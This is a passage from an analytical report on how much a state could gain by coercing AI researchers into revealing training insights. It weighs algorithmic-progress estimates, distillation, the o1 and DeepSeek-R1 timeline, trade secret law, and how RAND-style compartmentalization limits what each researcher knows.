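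A coercer's client is probably behind the leaders, so the speed of catching up may be more relevant. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an already achieved level of capability falls. For each level, the author drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with the least compute. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and a subjectively weighted average fell about 60-fold. After considering other evidence too, the author expected a fall of about 20-fold in the coming year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

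Developers can also catch up without learning anyone's methods, through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities using 3 percent of the teacher's compute budget. A catch-up rate may partly reflect this kind of copying, which requires access to a finished model but not to secrets that researchers remember.

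Experiments have given lower figures than these statistical studies. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with older and newer methods, extrapolated the difference to 2023 computing budgets, and estimated about 2.1-fold a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 and found 1.57-fold a year. They expected a lower figure than the historical estimates, partly because some methods help only at larger scales.

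Anson Ho, who worked on both statistical papers, wrote in the Epoch AI essay that his best guess was about 10-fold a year once all training is included, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. He added that this guess might change from day to day.

The next table applies the formula to an insight with a multiplier of 3, using each central estimate in turn.

| Estimate | Algorithmic gain a year | Months saved, compute fixed | Months saved, compute growing fivefold a year |
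|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | 29 | 6.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 18 | 5.6 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 12 | 4.9 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | 10× | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| MIRI (author's expectation) | 20× | 4.4 | 2.9 |

A remembered insight saves a rival that is quickly adding chips about three to six and a half months, whichever estimate is right, because most of that rival's growth comes from the chips. It saves a rival with fixed compute from about four months to more than two years, so the disagreement among researchers matters most for developers that can't expand their compute. Faster progress makes any given insight worth less time, because the rival would have made up the difference sooner.

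These figures mostly concern pretraining. According to Epoch AI, developers have published too little about the compute they use after pretraining for anyone to measure a reliable trend. The essay lists an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, gained the equivalent of about ten times as much pretraining compute on some science and mathematics tests, though they also cost more to run. If that estimate is right, the idea behind them would have saved a rival about ten months at g = 15. An insider could have explained the basics in a few sentences.

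### A few large ideas or many small ones

How much of this progress one person could remember depends partly on whether it came from a few large ideas or many small ones. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by replacing components of a small transformer, one at a time, with alternatives such as older versions, and measuring how much compute each variant needed to reach the same error. Most of the changes made less than a factor of 2 difference. The individual gains, including the gain from adopting the transformer itself, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the measured total was only 7.9 because the improvements partly overlap.

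Patel and Han's results show a similar shortfall. Over the six years, better data had a multiplier of 12.0 and better model recipes had one of 3.7. If the two multiplied, the total would be about 44, but their joint rate of 1.57-fold a year compounds to only about 15. A rival that already has a good recipe should therefore expect to gain less from a stolen trick than the company that invented it did.

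Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 computing budgets and found that two changes accounted for 88 percent of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The larger was the move from the LSTM, a leading older design, to the transformer. The other was Chinchilla scaling, the finding that training a smaller model on more data can make better use of compute.

Chinchilla scaling shows how valuable a remembered sentence could be. Gundlach and colleagues estimate its multiplier at 3.7 for the budgets of 2023, assuming that developers had previously followed the older advice. At g = 15, that is worth about 5.8 months. Buck Shlegeris writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew these scaling laws before Google DeepMind published them. Before publication, a coercer could therefore have got the main point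 from somebody at any of the three companies. The coercer would have needed to find the right person in time, and to recognise that this insight mattered more than the many smaller tricks that person also knew.

If progress comes mainly from small improvements, one person's memory is worth less. Suppose, for simplicity, that ten tricks each have a multiplier of 1.2 and multiply fully. Their combined multiplier is 6.2, worth about eight months at g = 15. A researcher who knows only three of them can reveal a multiplier of 1.7, worth about two and a half months. Some of a company's progress seems to come this way. Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that in some weeks Anthropic made something like a 20 percent improvement in the efficiency of running its models.

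A third possibility is that most of the progress is in the data. Millidge argued for this view in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he thought that new architectures and training algorithms had recently begun to contribute more. Patel and Han tested it by pairing model recipes from different years with datasets from different years. They trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, a tiny amount of compute by industry standards, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Their figures of 12.0 for data and 3.7 for recipes come from this experiment.

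A researcher can explain from memory how her team chose a dataset, even though she can't recite the data itself. UltraFineWeb, the 2025 dataset in the experiment, relies on a classifier trained to predict which text will improve a model. A rival that has already copied much of the public web could apply that idea immediately. The researcher's memory would be less useful if her company's advantage came from data it had paid for, because a rival that learned what the company had ordered would still have to pay somebody to produce it. Surge AI, which supplies such data, had revenue of more than $1 billion, according to Epoch AI.

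Patel and Han doubt that their result means model research was unimportant. They suggest that its main contribution was to make large training runs possible, for example by preventing numerical failures and memory shortages. A multiplier does not capture this well. If a rival's large run keeps collapsing and a remembered fix would stabilize it, the fix may be worth the whole run, even if it would have saved almost nothing on a small one.

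### The same insight at different scales

Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of compute, although many estimates treat such a multiplier as fixed. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower error, which takes more compute. Extrapolating gives a multiplier of about 77 at 2017 compute budgets and 352 at 2023 budgets. The 2023 figure is for an early transformer trained under the older scaling advice.

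At g = 15, a multiplier of 7.9 is worth about nine months and one of 352 about two years and two months. The same explanation of the transformer would have been worth far more to a state with a huge cluster than to a start-up. But the multiplier of 352 is shaky because the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations, while the 2023 budget was about 10²², so the extrapolation covers a factor of more than 100,000. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that more thorough tuning of the LSTM might narrow the gap. Changes to the transformer since 2017, by contrast, gave much the same benefit at every size they tested.

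The multiplier also depends on what the rival already uses. In a mixture-of-experts model, only part of the network processes each word. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this design multiplies effective compute by about 2 relative to an ordinary transformer. A rival using an ordinary transformer could therefore roughly double its effective compute by adopting the idea, while one that already uses it would gain nothing.

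Small tests can miss methods that help only large models, and they can also make other methods look better than they are. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that look good at small scale but not at large scale. A company that has run the large tests knows which of its ideas still worked. If the engineer can remember which two ideas out of twenty did, a rival that learns this from her doesn't have to test the other eighteen. This saving is in addition to the multipliers from the two that worked.

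### Whether the secrets are decisive

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that American companies' secrets could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more compute. He thought export controls might triple China's computing costs, and considered it absurd to impose them while leaking secrets worth at least as much. He also wrote that many key secrets could be passed to a competitor in a short conversation. He cited, as a parallel, several people at trading firms who had told him that an hour's conversation could wipe out their firm's advantage.

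Aschenbrenner's factor of 10 to 100 is a forecast of the combined gain from everything the companies would discover over several years. He assumed a gain of half an order of magnitude (about 3.2-fold) each year, which compounds to a factor of 10 in two years and 100 in four. No single researcher is likely to know all of those discoveries, so his argument supports protecting a company's whole body of knowledge much better than it supports a figure of 10 or 100 for one person's memory.

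Amodei's remark that a few lines of code can hold a $100 million secret is easier to apply to one person. A trick that cuts computing costs by 10 percent saves $100 million on a billion-dollar training run, so the figure is plausible for a fairly modest trick at a very large company. On a $50 million run, the same trick saves $5 million. Amodei also told ChinaTalk that whether Chinese companies kept making models close to the best would depend on how many chips they could get. He seems to think secrets are very valuable but not enough on their own.

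Shlegeris, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that AI companies have "that much secret sauce". He points out that models with published weights are not far behind the best closed ones, despite being trained with less compute and worse data. He guesses that working inside a leading company would be about as useful to him as seeing two and a half months into the future, and says this is close to the median view of the company staff he has asked.

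That guess rated how much the information would help him make AI safer, so it does not directly contradict the case for secrecy. He ranks algorithms and architecture as the least important kind of inside knowledge for that purpose, and most of what a rival wants to know about efficiency would be of little use to him. He also talks regularly to people at the companies, so he starts with more knowledge than a foreign developer might. He acknowledges that developers of open models probably copy a good deal through distillation, which makes their algorithms look better than they are. Even if a rival gained only the same two and a half months, that would correspond to a multiplier of about 1.8 at g = 15, which a large developer would pay a lot for.

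Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is There "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure the secrets directly. They compared the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then used a regression to divide the differences in score among computing power, release date, developer and a remainder specific to each model. At the frontier, computing power accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. The compute behind the best model grew almost 5,000-fold during the period, while shared progress in methods was worth only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

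Among smaller models, however, some developers were up to 61 times more efficient than others. Efficiency also varied about 40-fold among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release date. A company's newest secrets could explain some of that variation, because the regression gives each developer one fixed level of efficiency for the whole period. But the differences it attributes to developers also include the effects of good datasets and the use of larger models as teachers, which an interrogated researcher could describe but not hand over.

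A secret can be valuable to a rival even when the leaders pulled ahead of older models mainly by using far more compute. If two developers have 100,000 chips each, an insight that makes compute three times as effective is like giving one of them another 200,000 chips. The same insight would do little to help a developer with 1,000 chips match either of them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that an insight can be more valuable than a stolen model in one respect, because a developer can reuse it in every later model. If an adversary had learned how to train models from human feedback before researchers published the method, it would have gained no finished model, but it could have improved each one it trained from then on. It would still have needed its own compute, data and engineers.

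### DeepSeek and the need for chips

DeepSeek is the usual example of good methods making up for scarce hardware. According to public reports cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, its V3 and R1 models came close to leading American models on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute and budget. DeepSeek put the computing cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware and put its total capital spending on servers at about $1.6 billion.

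These figures can all be correct because they measure different things. The $5.6 million covers one successful run, whereas the hardware estimates cover machines that DeepSeek can use for years to run experiments and serve customers as well as to train models. A rival with a complete recipe and rented chips would pay something closer to the smaller figure to repeat the run, but the larger figures are a better guide to what a rival would spend to develop such recipes and keep improving on them.

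Amodei thought the models were less surprising than people supposed. He told ChinaTalk that costs had been falling about fourfold a year and that DeepSeek's model was on that curve when compared with American models trained six months to a year earlier. On that trend, the saving should be twofold to fourfold. A tenfold saving would put DeepSeek 2.5 to 5 times ahead of the trend, but outsiders don't know the American companies' costs well enough to tell which account is right. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls, so he had reasons to play down the achievement.

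Mertens and colleagues also found nothing extraordinary about DeepSeek. They estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times more efficiently than small developers did, and that Microsoft used it 60.5 times more efficiently. These estimates cover all of each developer's models, so they do not isolate V3. Microsoft's small Phi models also learned from synthetic data, which larger models often produce, and counts of training compute usually leave out the compute that went into those larger models.

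DeepSeek's success is consistent with the claim that a recipient needs its own resources. Amodei said it probably had about 50,000 chips of various kinds, which the company had not confirmed, and called its engineers talented. But one well-equipped company's success doesn't show that a poorly equipped one would fail. There is also no good evidence that DeepSeek obtained anyone's secrets from a researcher's memory. Amodei declined to comment on reports that it had distilled an OpenAI model, which would have required only access to that model's answers.

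DeepSeek has also published detailed accounts of how it built V3 and R1. Readers can learn more about its methods from them than a coercer could extract in an afternoon, but a group with no cluster still can't train a comparable model. An insight with a multiplier of 3 would save perhaps five months for an American company that can buy as many chips as it can afford. It would probably save the most time for a developer like DeepSeek, which has the engineers to use it and a large cluster that export controls make hard to expand.

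## How soon rivals learn the same things without coercion

How much a rival gains from coercion depends on when it would have learned the same thing anyway. A method that triples effective compute is worth about five months to a fast-growing rival that would otherwise have gone without it. If someone else is going to publish the same method in six weeks, threatening an engineer's parents to get it gains the rival only six weeks.

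### Two ways to lose an advantage

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define an insight's shelf life as the time until something better replaces it or someone else finds it, whichever comes first. Suppose a new way to filter training data will be obsolete in a year, and a rival's own researchers would get it working in five months. If the rival forces someone to reveal the method today and needs two months to make it work, it gains three months of use.

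A method that a leading company has abandoned may still be better than what a developer two years behind uses, so the engineer's out-of-date knowledge can be worth more to that developer than her employer would suppose. Her employer loses its exclusive advantage when any competitor finds the method independently, whereas the coercer cares only about when his own client would find it. A foreign laboratory might still pay a lot for a trick that three American companies already know.

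A rival can usually learn a method in several ways, which shortens its average wait. Suppose, for illustration, that its own research, a published paper and a new employee would each supply the method after twelve months on average, independently and with the same chance every month. With all three available, the average wait would be a third as long, or four months. If competitors stopped publishing and the rival couldn't hire, the average wait would return to twelve months, making coercion more attractive.

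### Papers, open models and copied answers

The easiest way for rivals to learn the same things is to read published research. A paper usually explains an idea and gives evidence that it works, but it may leave out settings, data and failed attempts. A good team can often fill the gaps. Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small group of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, using limited public information.

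Some developers publish a model's weights as well, often with a technical report. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see its architecture, because the software that runs it must specify how its parts fit together. Buck Shlegeris says that outsiders can also learn a good deal from open models about training, including reinforcement learning, but that the developers keep some things secret, such as the mix of data. Outsiders can learn a closed company's secret from an open model only if that model's developer has already discovered or copied it.

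A developer that distils a rival's model, by training on its answers, doesn't need to know how that model works. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, said that Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. She said that developers can't steal a whole model through distillation but can use it to speed up or skip some phases of training. She thought it unlikely to be the main reason that Chinese companies keep up.

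Distillation can require only a modest amount of text. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Smaller student models do worse. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent, a student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. Ho tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the computing power a developer needs severalfold across a broad range of abilities, though probably not tenfold.

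The student learns to produce similar answers, but its developer doesn't learn how the teacher's developer got them. The answers don't show what reward the company used in training or which others it tried first. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Ho cites, points out that strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. A rival can get close to the company's last model by copying answers, but it needs methods to build a better one. Even after distilling everything it can, it would therefore still want to question the engineer.

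Outsiders can also draw conclusions from how a product behaves. Ho infers from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models that they may have several times fewer weights than the models they came from. Users could see that reasoning models worked through a problem before answering, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count this general idea among the insights that outsiders can readily reverse-engineer. Shlegeris expects outsiders to learn less about the models themselves as companies sell more complete applications, such as coding agents, which make it harder to tell what the model is doing.

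### Why a lag in capability is not a lag in methods

Epoch AI has measured how long the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, or about 7 points. Since January 2026, the average has been four months, or 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

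The lag is longer for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It tested GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On a simulated attack on a corporate network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. A newer estimate, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page and dated 16 October 2026, puts the successor model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber capabilities.

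These estimates depend on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Part of that difference may arise because testers pay outside companies to run open models, and a poor installation can lower a model's score. Good scores also do not guarantee usefulness. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement over its release.

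Even a perfect measurement of capability would not show when a rival learned a method. Suppose a company discovers a method in January and releases a model trained with it in July, and a rival releases an equally good model in November. The measured lag between the releases is four months. If the rival worked out the method in August, after trying the company's model, it was seven months behind in knowledge. If it had known the method since February but had to wait for chips, it was one month behind. If it trained its model on answers from the company's model, it may not know the method even in November.

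The published figures probably understate the lag in methods because of distillation and overstate it because of a shortage of computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. Ho also points out that a company that understood a new model's methods on release day would still need perhaps three months to train its own model. That would account for most of a four-month lag.

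A coercer therefore can't work out the value of an interrogation from these figures. In the imaginary case above, he could have questioned somebody in January, six months before the model's release.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

As far as anyone knows, rivals worked out how to build reasoning models without inside information, and the dates are well documented. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason through a problem before answering. It said results improved with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the reasoning and did not disclose the training data, the algorithm or how it rewarded the model.

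Outsiders therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly what it was, but they had several versions to choose from. A developer could train a second model to score each step of the first model's reasoning. It could make the first model search through many partial solutions, as a chess program searches through moves. Or it could check only whether the final answer was right.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 with a paper that explained its choice of training rewards. A simple program could check the answers to mathematics and programming problems, and rewards based on those checks were enough to produce long and effective reasoning. DeepSeek also reported that scoring individual steps and searching through partial solutions had not worked well in its own attempts. A company that read the paper could avoid two expensive experiments. If nobody published this sort of information,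 a coercer would have to ask a researcher for it.

DeepSeek already had the algorithm, which it had published in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same problem several times. Each attempt gets a reward r, and the algorithm compares it with the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

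The standard deviation measures how much the rewards vary. Suppose the model makes eight attempts. Two are right and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Comparing attempts with one another removes the need for a second large model to predict how well each attempt should score.

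R1 appeared four months after o1-preview and was the first really capable open reasoning model, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. The same analysis found that open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4. Epoch AI recounts that several other companies also produced reasoning models within months of o1. Ho suggests that a breakthrough may work like the first four-minute mile, because competitors who see that something is possible put much more effort into doing it. OpenAI showed all its competitors that such a model was possible when it released the product.

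Shlegeris traces the work behind o1, then known as Q*, to November 2023 at the latest, so OpenAI kept the approach secret for at least ten months before releasing the model. Someone who coerced the right insider that month could have told DeepSeek about the approach fourteen months before R1. Coercion after o1's release could have saved DeepSeek four months at most. Fourteen months is a generous upper limit, because OpenAI's researchers may not have known in 2023 which version would work, and DeepSeek would have needed time to build its own.

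Shlegeris has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about the technique. This is hearsay, but the mistake would be easy to make, and a company that made it would see no reason to guard the people who remember the technique.

Reports that DeepSeek had distilled an OpenAI model make it unclear how independent its work was. However, OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, which would have made that reasoning harder to copy.

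### Researchers who change employers

Toner told the Senate committee that algorithmic secrets frequently pass between companies and countries in the heads of researchers who change jobs. The best-known contest for researchers began in mid-2025, when Meta recruited from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He was trying to keep those staff, so his figure may not be typical of what Meta paid.

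Meta released the group's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about nine months after forming the group. Epoch AI gave the model a score of 155.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 157.7 for GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. Meta had therefore come close to the leading models, but the recruits' knowledge doesn't fully explain this, because Meta also had an enormous supply of chips and many capable researchers of its own.

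New employees can answer follow-up questions and pass on tacit skill, which a coercer could not get in an afternoon. They also have a strong incentive to help, because their careers depend on the result.

Former employers sometimes go to court over such moves. Elon Musk's company xAI says that eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025. It accused two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, of copying source code and other confidential material, and it sued OpenAI, alleging that it had encouraged the theft. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reported that she found xAI had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI itself.

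xAI tried again with an amended complaint, which she dismissed on 15 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she ruled that asking a candidate about past projects is a routine part of hiring and doesn't amount to encouraging theft. The dismissal was with prejudice, according to MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026), so xAI can't bring the same claims again and could continue only by appealing. Its separate suit against Li was still open in June, and he denied wrongdoing, as The Next Web (2026) reported.

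### How courts treat remembered knowledge

The xAI case concerned copied files, but many researchers leave with only what they remember. American law protects trade secrets even when they are memorised. In *Al Minor & Associates v. Martin* (2008), the Supreme Court of Ohio held that a client list was still a trade secret even though a former employee had used it from memory. But employees may take their general skill and experience to a new job. A researcher's sense of when a training run is going wrong would probably count as skill, and an unpublished formula for the learning rate might be a secret, but most of what she knows is somewhere between the two.

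Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company is liable if it acquires, discloses or uses a secret by improper means, which include theft, bribery and espionage. Independently working out the same method is lawful, as is reverse-engineering a product. The Act also bars judges from restricting someone's new job merely because of what she knows. Her former employer needs evidence that she is likely to misuse that information.

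Courts in some states make it easier to stop a researcher from moving to a competitor because they accept the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, the idea that a person in a sufficiently similar job can't help using her old employer's secrets. California, where many of the leading AI companies have their headquarters, rejects this doctrine. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, traces the rejection to *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). The court reasoned that the doctrine would turn an ordinary employment contract into a ban on working for competitors, which California does not allow. A former employer in California also has to show that someone improperly acquired, disclosed or used a secret, because possessing one isn't enough for liability.

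It is hard to show from outside an AI company that it used stolen information. Beck Reed Riden describes a 2019 case in which WeRide, a self-driving car company, accused a former executive of taking its code to a new competitor. The competitor demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after he left. WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed this independently so quickly, and the court ordered a preliminary injunction. AI companies improve their models so often that a sudden advance is much weaker evidence of theft. When several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of o1, their speed alone could not have shown that any of them had used stolen information.

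These rules make hiring a fairly safe way for a company to gain from another company's experience. They would do much less to deter a coercer working for a foreign government, because he is already committing a serious crime and may be beyond the reach of American courts.

### Whether coercion is worth a state's trouble

Coercing researchers probably adds little for a state that already has strong developers and wants to know how a released product works. It can read papers and download open models for free, and its companies can distil closed ones. If it waits a few months, it may get a version of most visible advances. A failed threat could lead to arrests, sanctions and tighter security at every company it wants to learn from, so a government might conclude that threatening researchers is hardly worth the risk.

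The case that rivals will soon learn the same things anyway is weaker when companies stop explaining their work. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI gave the model's size and described its training data. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training method, computing power and data, and cited competition as one reason. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategic papers about generative AI. Someone at the company could describe the method in an embargoed paper on the day the embargo began.

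Companies can also keep their best models to themselves, which prevents outsiders from distilling them or studying how they behave. Shlegeris says competition currently pushes companies to release models soon after testing them. He expects this to change if one company's AI systems speed up its research enough to put it well ahead. That company would then have less need to release its models, and a two-month lead might represent far more progress than it does now.

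The four-month lag describes whole models, each of which combines many methods, some of them already public. A coercer can instead look for a single method that the product doesn't reveal, and for a person who knows it. Failed experiments are particularly hard to learn about in other ways, since companies rarely publish them and a finished model doesn't show them. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, according to Epoch AI. Ho takes this as a sign that what they learn from competitors doesn't save them the cost of finding out what works. An insider who could tell them which experiments to skip might save them a good part of that money.

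Finally, some rivals can't hire the people they want. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The difference is still about twofold after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A military laboratory under sanctions would have even less to offer, and a researcher who is happy in California may refuse any salary it could pay. But if her parents live in the country that runs the laboratory, its government can pressure her through them without persuading her to move.

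## How compartmentalization limits what each researcher knows

A government that threatens a researcher's parents may learn everything she remembers, but her employer can partly control how much she knows. Compartmentalization still protects some information even if she discloses everything, because she can't reveal what nobody told her, but it doesn't protect the knowledge she does have.

Gaps in what British scientists had learned at Los Alamos delayed Britain's atomic bomb but did not prevent it. A company that divides knowledge among its researchers should probably expect, at most, to delay an adversary in the same way.

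### Dividing knowledge and guarding files

Compartmentalization divides knowledge among groups so that each has only part of it. Companies usually combine it with access controls, classification and a need-to-know rule, and the four are easy to confuse. Access controls decide who may open a file. Classification gives the file a label, such as "internal" or "highly restricted", so that staff know how carefully to handle it. Under a need-to-know rule, colleagues tell a researcher only what her task requires.

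A company with excellent access controls and careful labels could still let all 300 of its researchers read everything with the top label, and a coercer could then threaten any of them for that information. By contrast, two founders who split the work and never discuss it have compartments without any software.

A need-to-know rule applies to each request separately, so a researcher who makes forty reasonable requests over three years may end up knowing most of the training recipe without anyone breaking the rule. Compartmentalization limits how much she knows in total. It requires someone to check what she already knows before telling her more, which few companies would do without a formal system.

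### RAND's five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their framework partly on a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten of their twenty experts attended, and the rest contributed separately. The experts judged which of 44 ways to steal an insight each class of attacker could use, and how well various defences would work. The research team compared the two sets of answers to find security levels that were too weak or too strong. The team took 38 of the 44 ways from RAND's earlier study of model weights and added six, including elicitation and the risk from former employees, both of which depend on what people remember.

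Each insight security level (ISL) describes the protection a company would probably need against one class of attacker. RAND defines the classes by people, time and money.

| Level | Attacker, at most | How the company divides knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | One person with some expertise, several days, $1,000 | It doesn't |
| ISL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Managers share sensitive research only with teams that need it |
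| ISL3 | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider | Documented groups, with software that enforces the boundaries |
| ISL4 | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million | Separate encryption for each group |
| ISL5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers |

These budgets fit hacking better than coercion. Somebody who knows where a researcher's parents live may need only a telephone to make a threat, which would put him in the lowest-budget class. A company at ISL1 has no compartments to limit what he learns. A company that worries mainly about coercion might therefore want to divide its knowledge well before it needs the other protections of a high level. RAND's framework allows this, since it presents the levels as benchmarks and leaves each company to decide which insights to protect and how strongly.

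The experts strongly agreed that protecting insights requires compartmentalization, but disagreed about whether the strictest measures are worth the lost productivity. Most of them were security specialists, including three in human-intelligence attacks, and only one took part as an expert in AI research. They were well qualified to judge how secrets leak, but perhaps less qualified to judge how much of a training recipe a researcher can work without knowing.

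### A question about data

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary company whose training team has developed a recipe that reaches a given capability with much less compute than competitors use. Dr Chen, who works on the data team, has to decide which data to collect next, so she needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data mix.

With no security, she asks a colleague for the recipe on Slack. He pastes all of it, with its settings and the analysis behind them, into a channel that dozens of employees can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. At ISL1, the company encrypts and logs its messages and requires a proper login, but any employee can open any team's documents, so she reads the full recipe there. A coercer who questioned her would learn about as much in either case.

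At ISL2, she has no access to the training team's documents. Her manager passes her question to the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. The summary answers her question without revealing the training recipe.

At ISL3, the company calls the training group ALPINE and the data group SUMMIT, codewords that reveal nothing about their work. A researcher in ALPINE writes the summary, leaving out the techniques and settings. The company sends it through a channel that logs the transfer. The channel also raises an alert, because ALPINE has never sent anything to SUMMIT. At ISL4, two people in ALPINE have to approve the request. Each group has its own encryption keys, and Dr Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked.

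At ISL5, the groups work in separate, shielded buildings, and Dr Chen doesn't know who belongs to ALPINE. She sends her question through an administrative office whose staff can't see technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it on removable media to a handover point.

The case mainly concerns what an attacker would get by breaking into Dr Chen's account or recruiting her as a spy. Many of the precautions make no difference against a coercer who only questions her.

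| Step | Level | Does it limit what Dr Chen can tell a coercer? |
|---|---|---|
| Summary instead of the full recipe | ISL2 | Yes, because she never learns the techniques or settings |
| Separate non-disclosure agreement for each group | ISL3 | No |
| Tags that restrict the copying of files | ISL3 | No, they protect files |
| Logs and alerts for transfers between groups | ISL3 | Indirectly, by exposing anyone who collects from many groups |
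| Separate keys and marked copies | ISL4 | No, they protect files and help to trace leaks |
| Approval by two people | ISL4 | Perhaps, if one of them notices that a summary gives away too much |
| Separate buildings and hidden membership | ISL5 | Yes, because she overhears less and can't name ALPINE's staff |
| Membership of only one top-level group at a time | ISL5 | Yes |

Dr Chen's knowledge shrinks most between ISL1 and ISL2, when a manager decides to send a summary. The technical measures at ISL3 and ISL4 make it much harder for her to get the full recipe by other means, such as a careless colleague's files, but they do little to reduce what she has learned legitimately.

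The summary can also reveal more than its author intended. Suppose it includes the fact that the recipe loses most of its advantage when the data contain little computer code. A rival's engineers could infer something about how the recipe works, and would know where to look for the rest. If Dr Chen asks a similar question every month, she may have enough answers after a year to work out a good part of the recipe herself. The person who writes the summaries would have to consider what all of them together reveal.

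The most obvious weakness is that a coercer would rather question somebody in ALPINE, who knows the recipe at every level, including ISL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could recruit or coerce people in each group separately, but say that the resources needed for an attack would grow with the number of groups.

### Twelve insights in four groups

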